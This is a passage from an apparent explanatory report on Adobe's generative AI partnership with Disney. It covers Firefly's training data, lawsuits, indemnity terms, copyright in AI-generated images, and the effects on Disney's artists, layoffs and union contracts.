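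Film work also has technical requirements that an attractive picture may not meet. Many image generators produce files with 256 levels of brightness for each colour, while visual effects artists work with far more. If a dark sky has too few levels, bands appear when a colourist brightens it. Artists also need the foreground and background on separate layers so that they can put smoke between them or move a tree, which is difficult with a single flattened picture.

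The abandoned *Moana* shots were also visual effects, so StudioLAB is returning to an area where Disney has had trouble. Extending a street avoids the problem of replacing an actor's face, but it's still unclear who owns the result. Adobe, like Metaphysic, is an outside company that would need access to Disney's material.

### Highlights, documentaries and the archive at ESPN Edge

ESPN and Adobe have not shown a finished highlight, search tool or restored clip from their work together, and they seem to still be choosing their projects.

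To make highlights automatically, software first has to find the important moments. It can combine the official record of goals and fouls with crowd noise, the commentator's voice and the video. It then cuts the clips and puts them in order. None of this requires a model that generates new video, and WSC Sports, another ESPN Edge partner, already sells software for it. Adobe could help with the editing, such as by adding graphics in ESPN's style or making versions for phones. The phone versions require cropping a wide picture into a tall one while keeping the ball in the frame.

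The models may be most useful for searching the archive. Software can transcribe old commentary and turn frames into lists of numbers, much like those used to compare drawings of Mickey. A documentary editor could then search for a goalkeeper celebrating in the snow without knowing the match or the year. A mistake would usually waste only a few seconds, because the editor can watch the clip before using it.

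Restoring old footage is riskier. A frame from an old broadcast might contain about 640 × 480 pixels, while a 4K frame contains 3,840 × 2,160, which is 27 times as many. Neighbouring frames can supply some of the missing detail, but a generative model has to invent much of the rest. Invented grass is unlikely to matter, but an invented shirt number could misidentify a player in a documentary, and a slightly misplaced ball could make a save look like a goal.

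## Training data, legal risk and who owns the images

In their November release, Adobe and Disney promise that the private models will generate "commercially safe" pictures, but they don't define the phrase. It combines three promises: that Adobe had the right to use its training material, that the pictures don't infringe anyone's rights, and that Adobe will pay if somebody sues anyway.

Permission to train on an image does not rule out copyright claims over what the model generates. For example, a photographer might let Adobe train on a picture of a street with another artist's mural in the background. If Firefly later generates something very close to the mural, the muralist can object, whatever the photographer agreed to. Adobe does not address this on its page for prospective Foundry clients, where it reasons that its right to train on its data makes the outputs "100% commercially safe".

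### What Firefly learned from

Disney owns most of the material it contributes, so the main doubts are about the base model. In June, Adobe (2026) wrote only that Disney's models "can be" built on top of Firefly, though it has stated this more firmly elsewhere. If Adobe built any of these models on a different base, its assurances about Firefly's training data would not apply to that model.

Adobe usually describes this training data briefly. In a user FAQ updated on 10 November 2026, it mentions licensed content, such as pictures from its marketplace Adobe Stock, and public domain content. Its *Commitments to Creators* adds that Adobe doesn't mine the web.

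The fullest account is Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a disclosure that the European Union's AI Act requires. It covers Firefly Image Model 5, which Adobe released in October 2025. Adobe hasn't said which version of Firefly it used for Disney. The company reports training this one on more than a billion images and between 10,000 and a million hours of video, from these sources:

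- Pictures and video that it licensed from rightsholders or their representatives.
- Private collections from other third parties, which it doesn't name.
- OpenImages v7, a free collection of about nine million photographs published by Google, and other collections with permissive licences.
- Pictures that Adobe found on Flickr and on museum and educational websites, where the label put them in the public domain or waived the owner's rights.
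- Pictures generated by Adobe's own models.

Outsiders can't check the private collections without knowing their names. The free photographs may be mislabelled, because anyone can upload a stranger's picture to Flickr and mark it free to use. That label doesn't bind the real owner, and Google doesn't guarantee the licences in OpenImages. The nine million OpenImages photographs would make up less than 1% of the images, though, and Adobe's search for specific licences was much more careful than scraping whatever a website displays.

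### Pictures from Midjourney

In April 2024, Rachel Metz and Brody Ford reported for Bloomberg that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures that contributors had uploaded to Adobe Stock, including some from Midjourney. Adobe put the AI-generated share at about 5% of the training images. It said moderators check every Stock submission, including those made with AI, for trademarks, logos, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

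Moderation of this kind can keep out a Midjourney picture of Darth Vader, but it doesn't resolve the main objection, which is that Midjourney was trained on the work of artists who never gave permission. Adobe licensed each Midjourney image from the person who typed the prompt, but that person may have held few rights in it.

The legal risk from these pictures looks small, since a landscape doesn't infringe a painter's copyright just because the model that generated it was trained on her work. The greater risk is embarrassment, particularly for Disney. It is suing Midjourney over the copying of its films, yet its own private models may be built on a model trained partly on Midjourney's output.

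Adobe hasn't published the share for later versions. In September 2026, it told contributors that it still considers their AI-generated pictures for training. In the European summary, Adobe mentions synthetic pictures only from its own models. But the summary's question about synthetic data covers only data that a developer made or commissioned, so Midjourney pictures from Adobe Stock could count as licensed material instead.

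### What Adobe pays photographers

Adobe pays Stock contributors a yearly Firefly bonus. The fourth arrived on 17 September 2026. Adobe based it on the content it considered for training in the year to 2 June and the number of licences customers bought for that content in the same period. Adobe didn't publish the formula, and pays the bonus at its own discretion.

Adobe also lowered the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for three months for people who received the bonus, presumably because it expected many of the payments to be small. Contributors cannot opt out of training while keeping their pictures on sale. Adobe says its agreements with them already allowed training, which would mean it was not obliged to pay the bonus.

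Gerald Carter, the founder of the picture library Diversity Photos, disputes this in PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026). He signed a contract with Adobe in 2018, before it had an image generator. The contract let Adobe use his pictures for developing "new features and services", which he took to mean improvements to the marketplace. In June 2023 he asked Adobe to leave his pictures out of its training data. Four months later, Adobe told him the contract covered training.

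Adobe offered Carter $1,173.93 for nearly 12,000 pictures, or about ten cents each, and he refused. He says a one-year licence to use his library for testing AI systems for bias can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the owner of a large library can charge far more for a specialised use than most photographers could.

Carter took the dispute to arbitration, where he dropped his negligence claim and lost all the others. In the negligence claim, he alleged that Adobe displayed his pictures without watermarks, which let other AI companies take them. He dropped it because a ruling on whether he could afford the proceedings would have cost him $24,000. Adobe has asked a court to confirm the award, and Carter wants it cancelled. Adobe did not respond to PetaPixel, so the published account is mostly his.

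The arbitrator's decision supports Adobe's claim that it had the legal right to train on Stock pictures, although it doesn't bind a court hearing another photographer's case. It does much less to support Adobe's reputation for respecting creators, because few people who signed a Stock contract in 2018 can have expected their pictures to help train a model that competes with them.

### Lawsuits over Adobe's training data

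Three authors have filed proposed class actions accusing Adobe of training on pirated books, and shareholders have sued its executives over what they told investors about AI.

| Case | Filed | Models concerned | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyon v. Adobe* | 16 December 2025 | SlimLM | Adobe trained on pirated books |
| *Kleiner v. Adobe* | 9 February 2026 | SlimLM | Adobe's training text included Books3, a collection of pirated books |
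| *Tanzer v. Adobe* | 18 May 2026 | SlimLM and Nemotron | Adobe used Books3, and worked with Nvidia on models trained on books from a pirate library |
| *Hirschberger v. Narayen* | 16 June 2026 | Firefly | Executives falsely told investors that Firefly was "commercially safe" |

SlimLM is a family of small language models for working with documents, as Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes in discussing Lyon's case. It doesn't generate pictures. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) also describes Kleiner's complaint as being about language models. *Kleiner v. Adobe* (2026) traces the books to SlimPajama, a large text collection that Adobe used to train SlimLM.

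In *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026), even Molly Tanzer's lawyers use Firefly as a good example. They argue that Adobe must know it should pay book authors, because it licenses pictures for Firefly and pays their creators. The lawyers relied on Adobe's own description, so their argument isn't evidence that Firefly's data is properly licensed, but they had no reason to flatter the company.

The shareholders' suit does concern Firefly. The shareholders sued on Adobe's behalf, so any money would go to the company. They also point to SlimPajama, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Adobe Shareholder Suit Targets Firefly's "Commercially Safe" AI Claims as Securities Fraud*, which relies on a Courthouse News report. SlimPajama is an odd basis for a complaint about an image generator because it contains only text. It could at most have helped to train the part of Firefly that interprets prompts.

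None of the four suits accuses Adobe of using images without permission to train Firefly. If the authors win, they will damage Adobe's claim to be unusually careful about training data, but Disney should be able to keep using its image models.

### Can a licensed model still infringe?

A model trained entirely on licensed pictures can still produce an infringing one. A licensed street photograph may include a copyrighted mural, or an Adobe Stock contributor may upload someone else's drawing. A user can also prompt the model to infringe by describing a rival studio's character closely enough. Under US copyright law, a copier can be liable without having meant any harm.

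Disney has an advantage because it owns the most recognisable things in its pictures. The *Frozen* model is meant to draw Elsa exactly as she appears in the film. The risk lies in her surroundings, where the model might draw a fountain that closely resembles one by a living sculptor. The Imagineer who asked for "an elegant fountain" would not know about the resemblance.

In its generative AI terms of 23 April 2026, Adobe (2026) disclaims any warranty that a generated picture won't violate other people's rights, and makes customers responsible for checking that they may use it. These terms are hard to reconcile with the claim "100% commercially safe", but Disney has its own contract with Adobe and may have obtained a stronger promise.

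Before Disney builds the fountain, it can search for similar ones, as a careful company would with a human artist's design. The search would cost much less than demolishing the fountain.

### Who pays if someone sues

Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2023) defines an indemnity as a promise by one party to a contract to take over the other's legal defence and pay the damages for certain claims. Adobe and Disney don't mention an indemnity in their release, and Adobe hasn't published indemnity terms for Foundry. Its terms for other products are the best available guide to what it normally offers.

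Under its April 2026 terms, Adobe indemnifies customers on certain business plans against claims that a Firefly picture infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, up to $10,000 per picture or claim. US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for a single wilfully infringed work, not including lawyers' fees.

Larger customers may get better terms. Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), a supplement to its licences for large organisations, also covers patents and has no $10,000 limit, although a customer's main contract could set another one. In both documents Adobe refuses to pay for claims that arise from:

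- A change to the picture, even one made in Photoshop.
- A combination of the picture with other material, such as a slogan.
- The context in which the customer uses the picture.
- A drawing or other non-text input that would have infringed by itself.
- Use of the picture after Adobe has told the customer to stop.

These exclusions matter to Imagineering because park designers change and combine nearly everything. They apply only to claims caused by the change itself. If an Imagineer repaints a lamp post and a sculptor then brings a claim over the fountain next to it, Disney should still be covered. If she had also made the fountain slightly taller, that coverage could be disputed.

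The indemnity similarly excludes infringement that comes from a user's drawing. If an Imagineer traces another artist's fountain and gives the tracing to the sketch-to-image model, Adobe doesn't pay. But the indemnity should apply if she draws only a circle and the model fills it with that artist's fountain, because the copied design came from the model.

Adobe's indemnity may not cover every tool Disney uses. The October 2024 list of covered features (Adobe, 2024) includes generating a picture from text, filling, extending or removing parts of a picture, and decorating letters, but it has no sketch-to-image or 3D tool. Adobe published another version in September 2025 and can add features at any time, but the 2024 version excludes anything Adobe labels as beta. Disney's early access to new technology could therefore give it the tools with the least legal protection, unless the companies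 have agreed otherwise.

#### When the problem comes from the client's archive

Adobe's *PSLT* (2025), the licence terms for its self-service Custom Models, counts a client's own training pictures as the customer's input. Adobe has no duty to pay for a legal claim over these pictures if they would have infringed by themselves. Adobe is unlikely to take on more of this risk in Foundry, because only the client knows the history of its archive.

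Disney's archive contains things that Disney doesn't own. For example, Disney built the Tower of Terror in Florida around *The Twilight Zone*, under a licence from CBS. Suppose drawings for the ride went into the training material and the licence didn't allow this. CBS would have a complaint against Disney, and Adobe would have a good argument for leaving Disney to deal with it. If someone can find the contracts, the check on a client's IP at the start of a Foundry project should catch such cases.

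### Models from other companies

Imagineers may also find other companies' models in the Firefly app. In November 2026, Adobe listed ByteDance, Google, Kling and OpenAI among its partners. Adobe didn't train the partners' models, and its commitments about licensed data cover only its own.

Adobe indemnifies customers against some of the legal risk. Since 8 May 2026, it has offered customers on certain plans a separate indemnity covering image and video models from Google and OpenAI (Adobe, 2026). The terms for this cover, Adobe's *PSLT* (2026), exclude claims over trademarks used in commerce and claims arising from data that a customer supplied for fine-tuning.

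| Model | What Adobe says about its training data | Indemnity in Adobe's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Licensed, openly licensed or public domain, plus pictures from Adobe's own models | Yes, for listed features on certain plans |
| Firefly Custom Models | As for Firefly, plus the client's material | Only through the client's Firefly plan, with the client's material treated as input |
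| Google and OpenAI models in Adobe's apps | No comparable assurance | Yes, for image and video models on certain plans |
| ByteDance and Kling models in Adobe's apps | No comparable assurance | Not on the list of covered partner models |
| Foundry | Built on Firefly models and the client's material | Terms not published |

Adobe offers to cover some legal claims over images made with Google's models, but it does not say that Google had permission to use everything it trained them on.

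Disney could find Adobe's cover hard to use, because it excludes pictures that a customer "reasonably should have known" were likely to infringe. Having accused Google of infringement, Disney would struggle to argue that it didn't know the risk. The simplest solution is for Disney to tell its staff to use only the private models and Firefly for work that might be seen outside the company.

### Keeping Disney's material separate

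Elsakr's assurance that a client's IP never goes back into the base model is technically easy to honour. Adobe can train a copy of Firefly on Disney's pictures and leave the original unchanged, so the parameters that other customers use would contain nothing from Disney.

In the European summary, Adobe also answered "No" when asked whether it had trained Image Model 5 on data from customers' use of its products. That answer deserves more weight than advertising because a false one could expose Adobe to penalties. But it covers only that model, with data up to September 2025, and no outsider has published an audit of how Adobe separates Foundry clients.

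It is less clear what Adobe learns from watching clients work. In the Custom Models terms, Adobe reserves the right to improve its products based on how customers use beta versions. This could mean noticing that designers reject most pictures of hands, which doesn't require training on anyone's pictures. Disney would still want a narrower clause for a tool its staff use to design unannounced rides.

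### What it means to own an output

Adobe promises Foundry clients "full ownership of both training data and model outputs", but the phrase doesn't mention the model itself. With Custom Models, Adobe cannot give customers a copy of their model, because it works only with Firefly on Adobe's systems. If Adobe stops supporting the Firefly version it was built on, the customer has to train a new model. Adobe and Disney call Disney's models "proprietary", but this doesn't settle which company owns the parameters.

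Adobe's enterprise terms for generative AI forbid customers to train any AI system on what its tools generate (Adobe, 2026). A company could therefore own generated pictures of a character but be unable to use them to train another supplier's model. If Disney has accepted this rule, it needs to keep generated pictures separate from its other archives, or it could accidentally break the rule the next time it trains a model.

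Even unconditional ownership under a contract has a limit, because the contract binds only the companies that sign it. A promise from Adobe not to claim Disney's picture of a hotel lobby wouldn't stop a poster shop from copying it. Disney would need copyright to do that, and copyright comes from the law, not from Adobe. Adobe warns ordinary customers that an output "may not be protectable".

### The need for a human author

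US copyright law protects only works with a human author. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later.

Thaler's case was easy because he had disclaimed any human contribution. Disney's staff write prompts, draw sketches, reject bad results and retouch good ones, which raises the question of how much of this work counts as human authorship. The US Copyright Office gave its view in January 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*.

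Prompts alone are not enough to copyright an image, according to the US Copyright Office, because current tools don't give the user enough control over the result. Its example is a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the model, which also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Trying again many times doesn't change this. The Office had earlier refused to register a prize-winning Midjourney picture by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts. Allen challenged the refusal in court in 2024.

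The Office is more willing to register a work when a person arranges or edits the AI-generated material. The day after it published the report, it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image Kent Keirsey assembled by regenerating one area after another. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated parts. Keirsey ran Invoke, whose team later joined Adobe's Foundry group, so some of the people working on Foundry have dealt with this problem directly.

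The Office also explained in the report that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds keeps its copyright as a whole, even if the generated parts have none. Disney had worried about who would own the live-action *Moana* if it contained such parts. The report gives Disney less reason to worry about its planned film work. If a model extends a street in a film, others might be free to copy the added houses, but the film would still be protected.

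### How much of an Imagineer's sketch survives

*Rose Enigma*, by the artist Kris Kashtanova, is the Copyright Office's most useful example for Imagineering. Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and stems by hand, then gave the drawing and a prompt to an image generator. The generator produced a realistic picture in which the drawing was still recognisable.

The Office registered the picture but limited protection to the human drawing still visible in it, including the outline of the mask, the positions of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. Kashtanova could not claim the realistic skin, the light or the depth, which came from the model.

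The same reasoning would apply to the canoe from the invented *Moana* ride. The Imagineer drew the curve of the hull, the shape of the sail and the position of the child beside the canoe. If these elements are still recognisable in the generated picture, copyright should protect them there. Others could probably freely copy the wood grain, the reflections and any carvings that the model added.

The setting that controls how closely the model follows a sketch therefore affects the strength of the designer's copyright claim. At a high setting, the image keeps most of her drawing. A low setting can give more surprising results but weakens her claim, because the model may return a canoe with a different hull and sail. She would then have contributed little more than the idea of a canoe, which copyright doesn't protect.

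The designer can strengthen the copyright claim by editing the generated image. If she repaints the sail by hand, copyright protects her repainting. Disney should keep the pencil sketch and the edited layers, because applicants have to tell the Copyright Office which substantial parts of a work came from AI. Saving these files at the time is easier than reconstructing her work eight years later, when the ride opens and she has retired.

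The built canoe also raises a copyright problem unrelated to AI. US copyright doesn't protect the useful features of an object, so a hull shaped to carry four riders safely gets no protection, no matter who drew it. The carvings could qualify for protection as decoration, so there is more reason to have a human artist design them.

### Characters Disney already owns

Disney keeps its existing rights in a character even if a new picture of that character has weak protection. If an Imagineer prompts the model to draw Stitch as a lifeguard on a cruise ship, Disney may have no copyright in the new elements, such as the chair, the sunset and the composition. But Stitch comes from a 2002 film, and Disney's copyright in that film should last until the end of 2097.

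If a poster shop in Ohio copies a whole picture of Stitch with a chair and a sunset, Disney can sue over Stitch without claiming to own the chair or the sunset. If the shop cuts Stitch out and sells only the rest, Disney might be unable to stop it, though that would seldom be much of a loss.

The earliest version of Mickey Mouse, from *Steamboat Willie*, entered the US public domain in January 2024. If a model draws that Mickey from a prompt, Disney can't rely on copyright in the original character, and the new picture may have no copyright of its own. Disney still has trademarks, which stop sellers from misleading buyers about who made a product but don't stop every kind of copying. Disney has more protection for images of the later versions of Mickey that are still under copyright.

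### Characters that a model invents

A new character has not appeared in an earlier film. A designer working on a hotel, for example, might ask the model for a cheerful crab who runs a smoothie bar and get an orange crab with one huge claw, a striped apron and sleepy eyes. If the crab is popular, Disney might put him on the menus, the towels and a four-metre sign.

If the designer supplied only the prompt, Disney may have no copyright in the crab's appearance. Another hotel chain could then copy the picture, and Disney would need grounds other than copyright to object. Copyright in a sculptor's statue of the crab or an animator's later drawings would cover only what is original in those works, not the generated design.

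Trademark law could protect the crab once Disney uses him to show where the smoothies come from. Copyright would cover a human-written story about him, including his personality if the writer develops it in enough detail. Neither is as good as owning the drawing from the start, especially for a company that may want to put the crab in a film in ten years.

Disney can avoid most of this trouble by having an artist draw the crab first, settling the claw, the eyes and the apron. An hour of drawing is little work for a character who could be on sale for decades. The model can then place him in fifty different kitchens, and the artist's design remains protected wherever it is visible, as with *Rose Enigma*.

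Copyright protection may differ at Disney's parks abroad. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture that a man had generated with Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. A court that followed this reasoning could protect the smoothie crab at Shanghai Disneyland, even if anyone could copy it in Florida.

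## What the tools mean for Disney's artists

Adobe's models do work that Disney has paid artists to do. Adobe and Disney promise that artists will develop more ideas, while critics expect Disney to employ fewer artists.

### Tasks and jobs

The tools planned for Imagineering affect four tasks.

| Task | What a model could do | What an artist would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering a finished picture | Add colour, light and materials to a sketch | Draw the sketch and repaint mistakes |
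| Drawing variations | Generate dozens of versions of a hotel lobby | Decide what to vary and pick the best |
| Keeping characters consistent | Draw Stitch with the right ears | Compare him with the approved design |
| Building an early 3D model | Turn a flat picture into a rough shape | Correct the size and add hidden parts |

A concept artist's job also includes things the models don't do, such as asking an engineer how wide the doors must be or persuading an art director to cut a waterfall from a design.

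If ten artists spend half their time rendering pictures, and the sketch-to-image model makes rendering five times faster, they can do the same work in 60% of the time. Disney could then keep all ten and get two thirds more designs, or keep six and get as many as before. Its choice depends largely on how many designs it wants.

The tools would give an art director, who mostly chooses between pictures, more to choose from, but an illustrator whom Disney hires for six weeks to paint other people's sketches could lose the whole job. Junior artists often learn from this sort of work. If Disney stops hiring them, it may struggle in fifteen years to find people who notice mistakes such as a spiral on a sail that turns the wrong way.

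### The companies' case

In their joint release, Adobe and Disney call the models "human-centered and artist-led" and promise to protect "creators and their works", but they don't explain either phrase. "Artist-led" could mean that an artist draws the first sketch, but the phrase doesn't make clear whether she may refuse to use the model for the rest.

Kyle Laughlin of Imagineering describes a more specific benefit in Elsakr's post for Adobe, saying that artists can "spend more time on the creative details". But some of the "back and forth" he is glad to lose is paid work, such as when an illustrator paints a sixth version of a lobby because an art director asked for it.

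Elsakr told Axios that companies need to use AI because consumers expect a steady flow of new and personalised content. If she is right about demand, Disney could use all the extra designs and keep its artists. This is more plausible at Imagineering than in most of the company. Disney said in 2023 that it would invest about $60 billion in its parks and cruise ships over ten years, and Laughlin told Axios that his team was entering one of the most ambitious periods in its history. Still, neither company has promised to keep the number of artists steady.

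### What studies of artists have found

No published study measures how a private studio model affects the artists who use it. The closest evidence on jobs comes from *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), in which Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform. After public image generators appeared in 2022, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to work less exposed to AI.

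A client can drop a freelancer much more easily than Disney can dismiss an employee, so the figure is a poor forecast for Imagineering's permanent staff. It is more relevant to illustrators Disney hires by the project. The data also end in 2023, and image generators have become far better since then.

*What Disney layoffs tell us about the future of jobs* (Cameron, 2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on a survey of hundreds of finance chiefs. The survey found that AI had not meaningfully reduced total employment. The finance chiefs did not expect it to in the near term, but they did expect workers' tasks to change. Concept artists are such a small group that many could lose their jobs without affecting the results of a survey of the whole economy.

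In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators produced 25% more work, and each view was 50% more likely to earn a "favourite". Over time, their most original subjects became more original, but their average picture became less so. Disney might accept a less original average, since it builds only the best idea and discards the rest. However, the artists on the site chose to use AI, and artists whose employers require it may benefit less.

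A smaller experiment, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), is less encouraging. Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. People with an image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help, and stayed closer to the example. A model tuned on Disney's old designs could make this worse by suggesting similar designs. Imagineers who start with their own sketch have some protection, because they have an idea before they see the model's output.

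### The critics' case

Critics of the alliance doubt that Disney will use the time saved to benefit its artists. The summary of Lang's *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (2026), published on the news site Cartoon Brew, contrasted Disney's spending on automation with its layoffs. Disney would otherwise pay an artist to turn a sketch into finished concept art, so "automate" is a fair word for that task, though too strong for the artist's whole job.

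In the A.V. Club's *Disney picks Adobe as its new AI and price-hike partner*, Matt Schimkowitz suggested that the alliance "could help replace" the people Disney lays off. He called "artist-led" an interesting proposition for a company that was running out of employees to lay off. The piece is a sarcastic opinion column and gives no evidence that Disney plans such replacements. It also wrongly says that Disney sued Character.AI, when Disney only sent the company a warning letter.

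Shion Takeuchi, who created the Netflix series *Inside Job*, said in 2024 that executives had told her they hoped to automate storyboarding completely, according to Alexa (2024), in *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. Takeuchi didn't name their companies, so her account shows what some people in the industry wanted but doesn't show that Disney's executives were among them.

That January, a study commissioned by the Animation Guild and other artists' groups had predicted that AI would affect about 118,500 US jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4% of the total. According to Screen Daily, the study counted a job as affected if employers were likely to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. The figure was a forecast from organisations with a stake in the debate, and it does not measure how many jobs artists have since lost.

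### Disney's layoffs in 2026

Lang (2026), in *Disney’s Year Of Cuts Continues, Thousands More Layoffs Incoming*, describes four rounds of job cuts at Disney this year and, citing Bloomberg, plans for a much larger one.

| Date | Size | Departments named | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Undisclosed | Marketing | Disney merged its marketing departments |
| April | About 1,000 | Marketing, technology, film and television, including Marvel | Streamlining and a smaller Marvel slate |
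| July | Several hundred, including about 150 at Pixar | Film studios, television, ESPN and corporate functions | Restructuring, with leaner production at Pixar |
| September | Hundreds | Human resources and technology | Restructuring |
| November (plans) | Thousands | Undisclosed | Some managers must cut annual costs by 20% |

The 20% target is for costs, so it doesn't mean Disney will dismiss a fifth of its staff. Chief executive Josh D'Amaro reportedly wants to spend some of the savings on films, television, technology, parks and cruise ships. Disney wasn't in financial trouble when it made these cuts. Lang notes that its operating income rose by 21% in the quarter it reported in August.

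Quartz noted that Disney was preparing the April cuts before D'Amaro took over in March. The nearest thing to an official link between the cuts and technology is his memo to staff, in which he said he wanted "a more agile and technologically-enabled workforce" (Kotaku, 2026). The phrase could include generative AI, but it could equally refer to other technology.

Two Pixar employees described a new "long and lean" schedule to Cartoon Brew, according to *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Shift* (2026). Future films will get 16,500 person-weeks of labour, down from between 18,500 and more than 20,000, a cut of about 11% or more. Pixar's films had already taken more than $1.2 billion that year. Disney's layoffs included at least 116 people at Pixar's California headquarters, according to Fox Business' *Disney reportedly lays off hundreds of employees, Pixar hit hard*. Neither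 employee blamed AI, but a studio planning to use less labour on each film has an obvious reason to try it.

The September round of layoffs is the least relevant to artists. Revell (2026), in *Disney cuts hundreds of jobs across multiple departments*, described cuts in human resources and technology. mxdwn Movies (2026), citing Deadline, reported in *Layoffs Underway At Disney Under New CEO Josh D'Amaro* that film and television were exempt.

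None of these accounts names Imagineering or blames Adobe's tools. The timing also makes a direct link unlikely. In June, Adobe was still writing that Imagineers would "soon" use the models, and the film work with StudioLAB had not produced a finished tool by November. Disney could hardly have used these models to replace the film artists it laid off in April or July.

A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to become useful. Miranda Banks, who studies Hollywood labour at Loyola Marymount University, told Cameron that expectations of AI far exceed its current usefulness in Hollywood, and attributed the layoffs to shareholders' expectations. Paul Osterman of MIT pointed out that the reported reasons for the layoffs included both AI and ordinary pressures such as competition and weaker demand.

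Elsewhere, US employers cited AI for 120,136 job cuts announced this year up to September, or 21% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on the reasons employers give. Some may blame AI because it sounds better than poor sales, while others may leave it out to avoid bad publicity.

#### Marvel's concept artists

The dispute over AI is sharpest at Marvel, whose visual development team designs characters and costumes before filming. MickeyBlog's *Marvel Studios Reportedly Hit Hard by Latest Disney Layoffs* (2026), citing *Forbes*, reported that Disney had largely eliminated the team and would hire artists for each project instead. It attributed the cuts to a smaller production slate and cost savings, and ruled out AI. But Deseret News (2026), also citing *Forbes*, reported that the cuts were partly connected to the integration of AI.

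Sources inside Marvel told Popverse (2026) that fewer than 50 people across all of Marvel had lost their jobs, and denied that only a skeleton crew remained. But those laid off included experienced artists such as Andy Park, who had worked there since 2010 and led visual development on *Avengers: Doomsday*, according to Popverse's *Marvel Studios April 2026 layoffs included the director of visual development* (2026).

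The actress Evangeline Lilly, who played the Wasp in Marvel's films, accused Disney of replacing the artists with AI that had learned from their work. The OECD's *Disney Replaces Marvel Artists with AI, Leading to Mass Layoffs and Outcry* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, presents this as fact, but no public evidence shows that Marvel had such a model. The summary also reports that Disney laid off 8% of its workforce, which was roughly the share laid off at Marvel alone.

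Former members of the team told Gizmodo that, as comics fans who worked together for years, they had developed a recognisable Marvel style. One worried that future films would be less coherent without them. A model could learn that style from their drawings, but someone would still need to judge when to depart from it.

### Which unions represent the artists

The Animation Guild, Local 839 of the main film crew union, IATSE, represents artists at Disney's animation studios. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that its members approved a three-year contract with the major studios in December 2024, although three of the Guild's negotiators opposed the deal over AI. The Guild also has a separate 2024–2027 agreement for The Secret Lab, a former Disney effects company whose name remains in the contract. That agreement includes a section on AI (The Animation Guild, 2026).

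Other Disney staff have joined IATSE more recently. Production coordinators, supervisors and managers at Walt Disney Animation Studios approved their first contract in early 2025, with 93% in favour (Disney Food Blog, 2025). Visual effects workers at Walt Disney Pictures voted 13 to 0 to unionise in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, 2023). They and visual effects workers at Marvel ratified their first contracts in May 2025 (Knight, 2025). StudioLAB's first projects with Adobe are in visual effects, so these contracts may matter soon.

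Concept artists on live-action films often work under IATSE's Basic Agreement, which has a section on AI and lists Disney's 20th Century Studios among its signatories (Editors Guild, 2024).

It is unclear whether any union represents Imagineering's concept artists. The Animation Guild bargains for people who make animation, which may not include someone who designs hotels. The artists closest to Adobe's tools may therefore have the least protection.

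### What the contracts allow

Alexa reports that under the Guild's 2024 contract, artists can't refuse to use generative AI or stop a studio from training models on their work. The Guild told critics that studios would never have agreed to a ban, and that a ban would have sent the work to non-union artists without a contract's protection.

The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2026), a contract with Sony Pictures Animation, gives the details. It doesn't bind Disney, but it has the same definition of an AI system as the Secret Lab agreement. It also contains stray references to the studios' bargaining alliance, so the negotiators probably adapted it from the industry-wide contract.

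| Subject | Terms in the Sony contract |
|---|---|
| Required use | The studio may require artists to use AI or its output |
| Notice | The studio must give advance written notice to artists who might have to use generative AI |
| Consultation | Artists may ask to discuss the requirement and suggest alternatives, if the schedule allows |
| Prompts | The studio may not require artists to hand over their prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee |
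| Credit | Using AI doesn't reduce an artist's credit or other contract rights |
| Legal claims | The studio defends artists who followed its AI policies, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Meetings | The union can request meetings at least twice a year, on topics such as lost jobs and entry-level hiring |

If new technology permanently displaces an artist, the studio must try to retrain her for another available job or give her displacement pay. That amounts to three weeks' pay after five to nine years of service and nine weeks' pay after 18 or 19. An arbitrator can award money if the studio breaks a promise but cannot restrict the AI system.

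The contract also lets a studio temporarily test AI in real productions without triggering the rules on displacement. StudioLAB exists to run experiments, so similar wording at Disney could delay those protections until a tool moves into regular use. The requirement to notify artists would still apply during a test.

Directors have bargained for more than the Sony contract provides. The directors' union DGA (2026) put terms to its members in June 2026 that renew a guarantee that a person must do a director's work and add control over AI-generated footage. The parties to the Sony contract agreed that an AI system "is not a person", but they didn't reserve any drawing task for people.

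The Animation Guild's *Stewie Production Staff Employees Local 839 Agreement* (2026) covers the production staff of the series *Stewie*, who organise the work rather than draw it. For most of Disney's animation artists, the next real chance to change the AI terms is in 2027, when the three-year contract runs out.

### Consent and pay for the archive

Imagineering's archive contains decades of work by employees and contractors. Under US law, an employer is normally the legal author of what employees make as part of their jobs. Disney can therefore copy an employee's old castle painting for training without asking her, unless her contract requires it.

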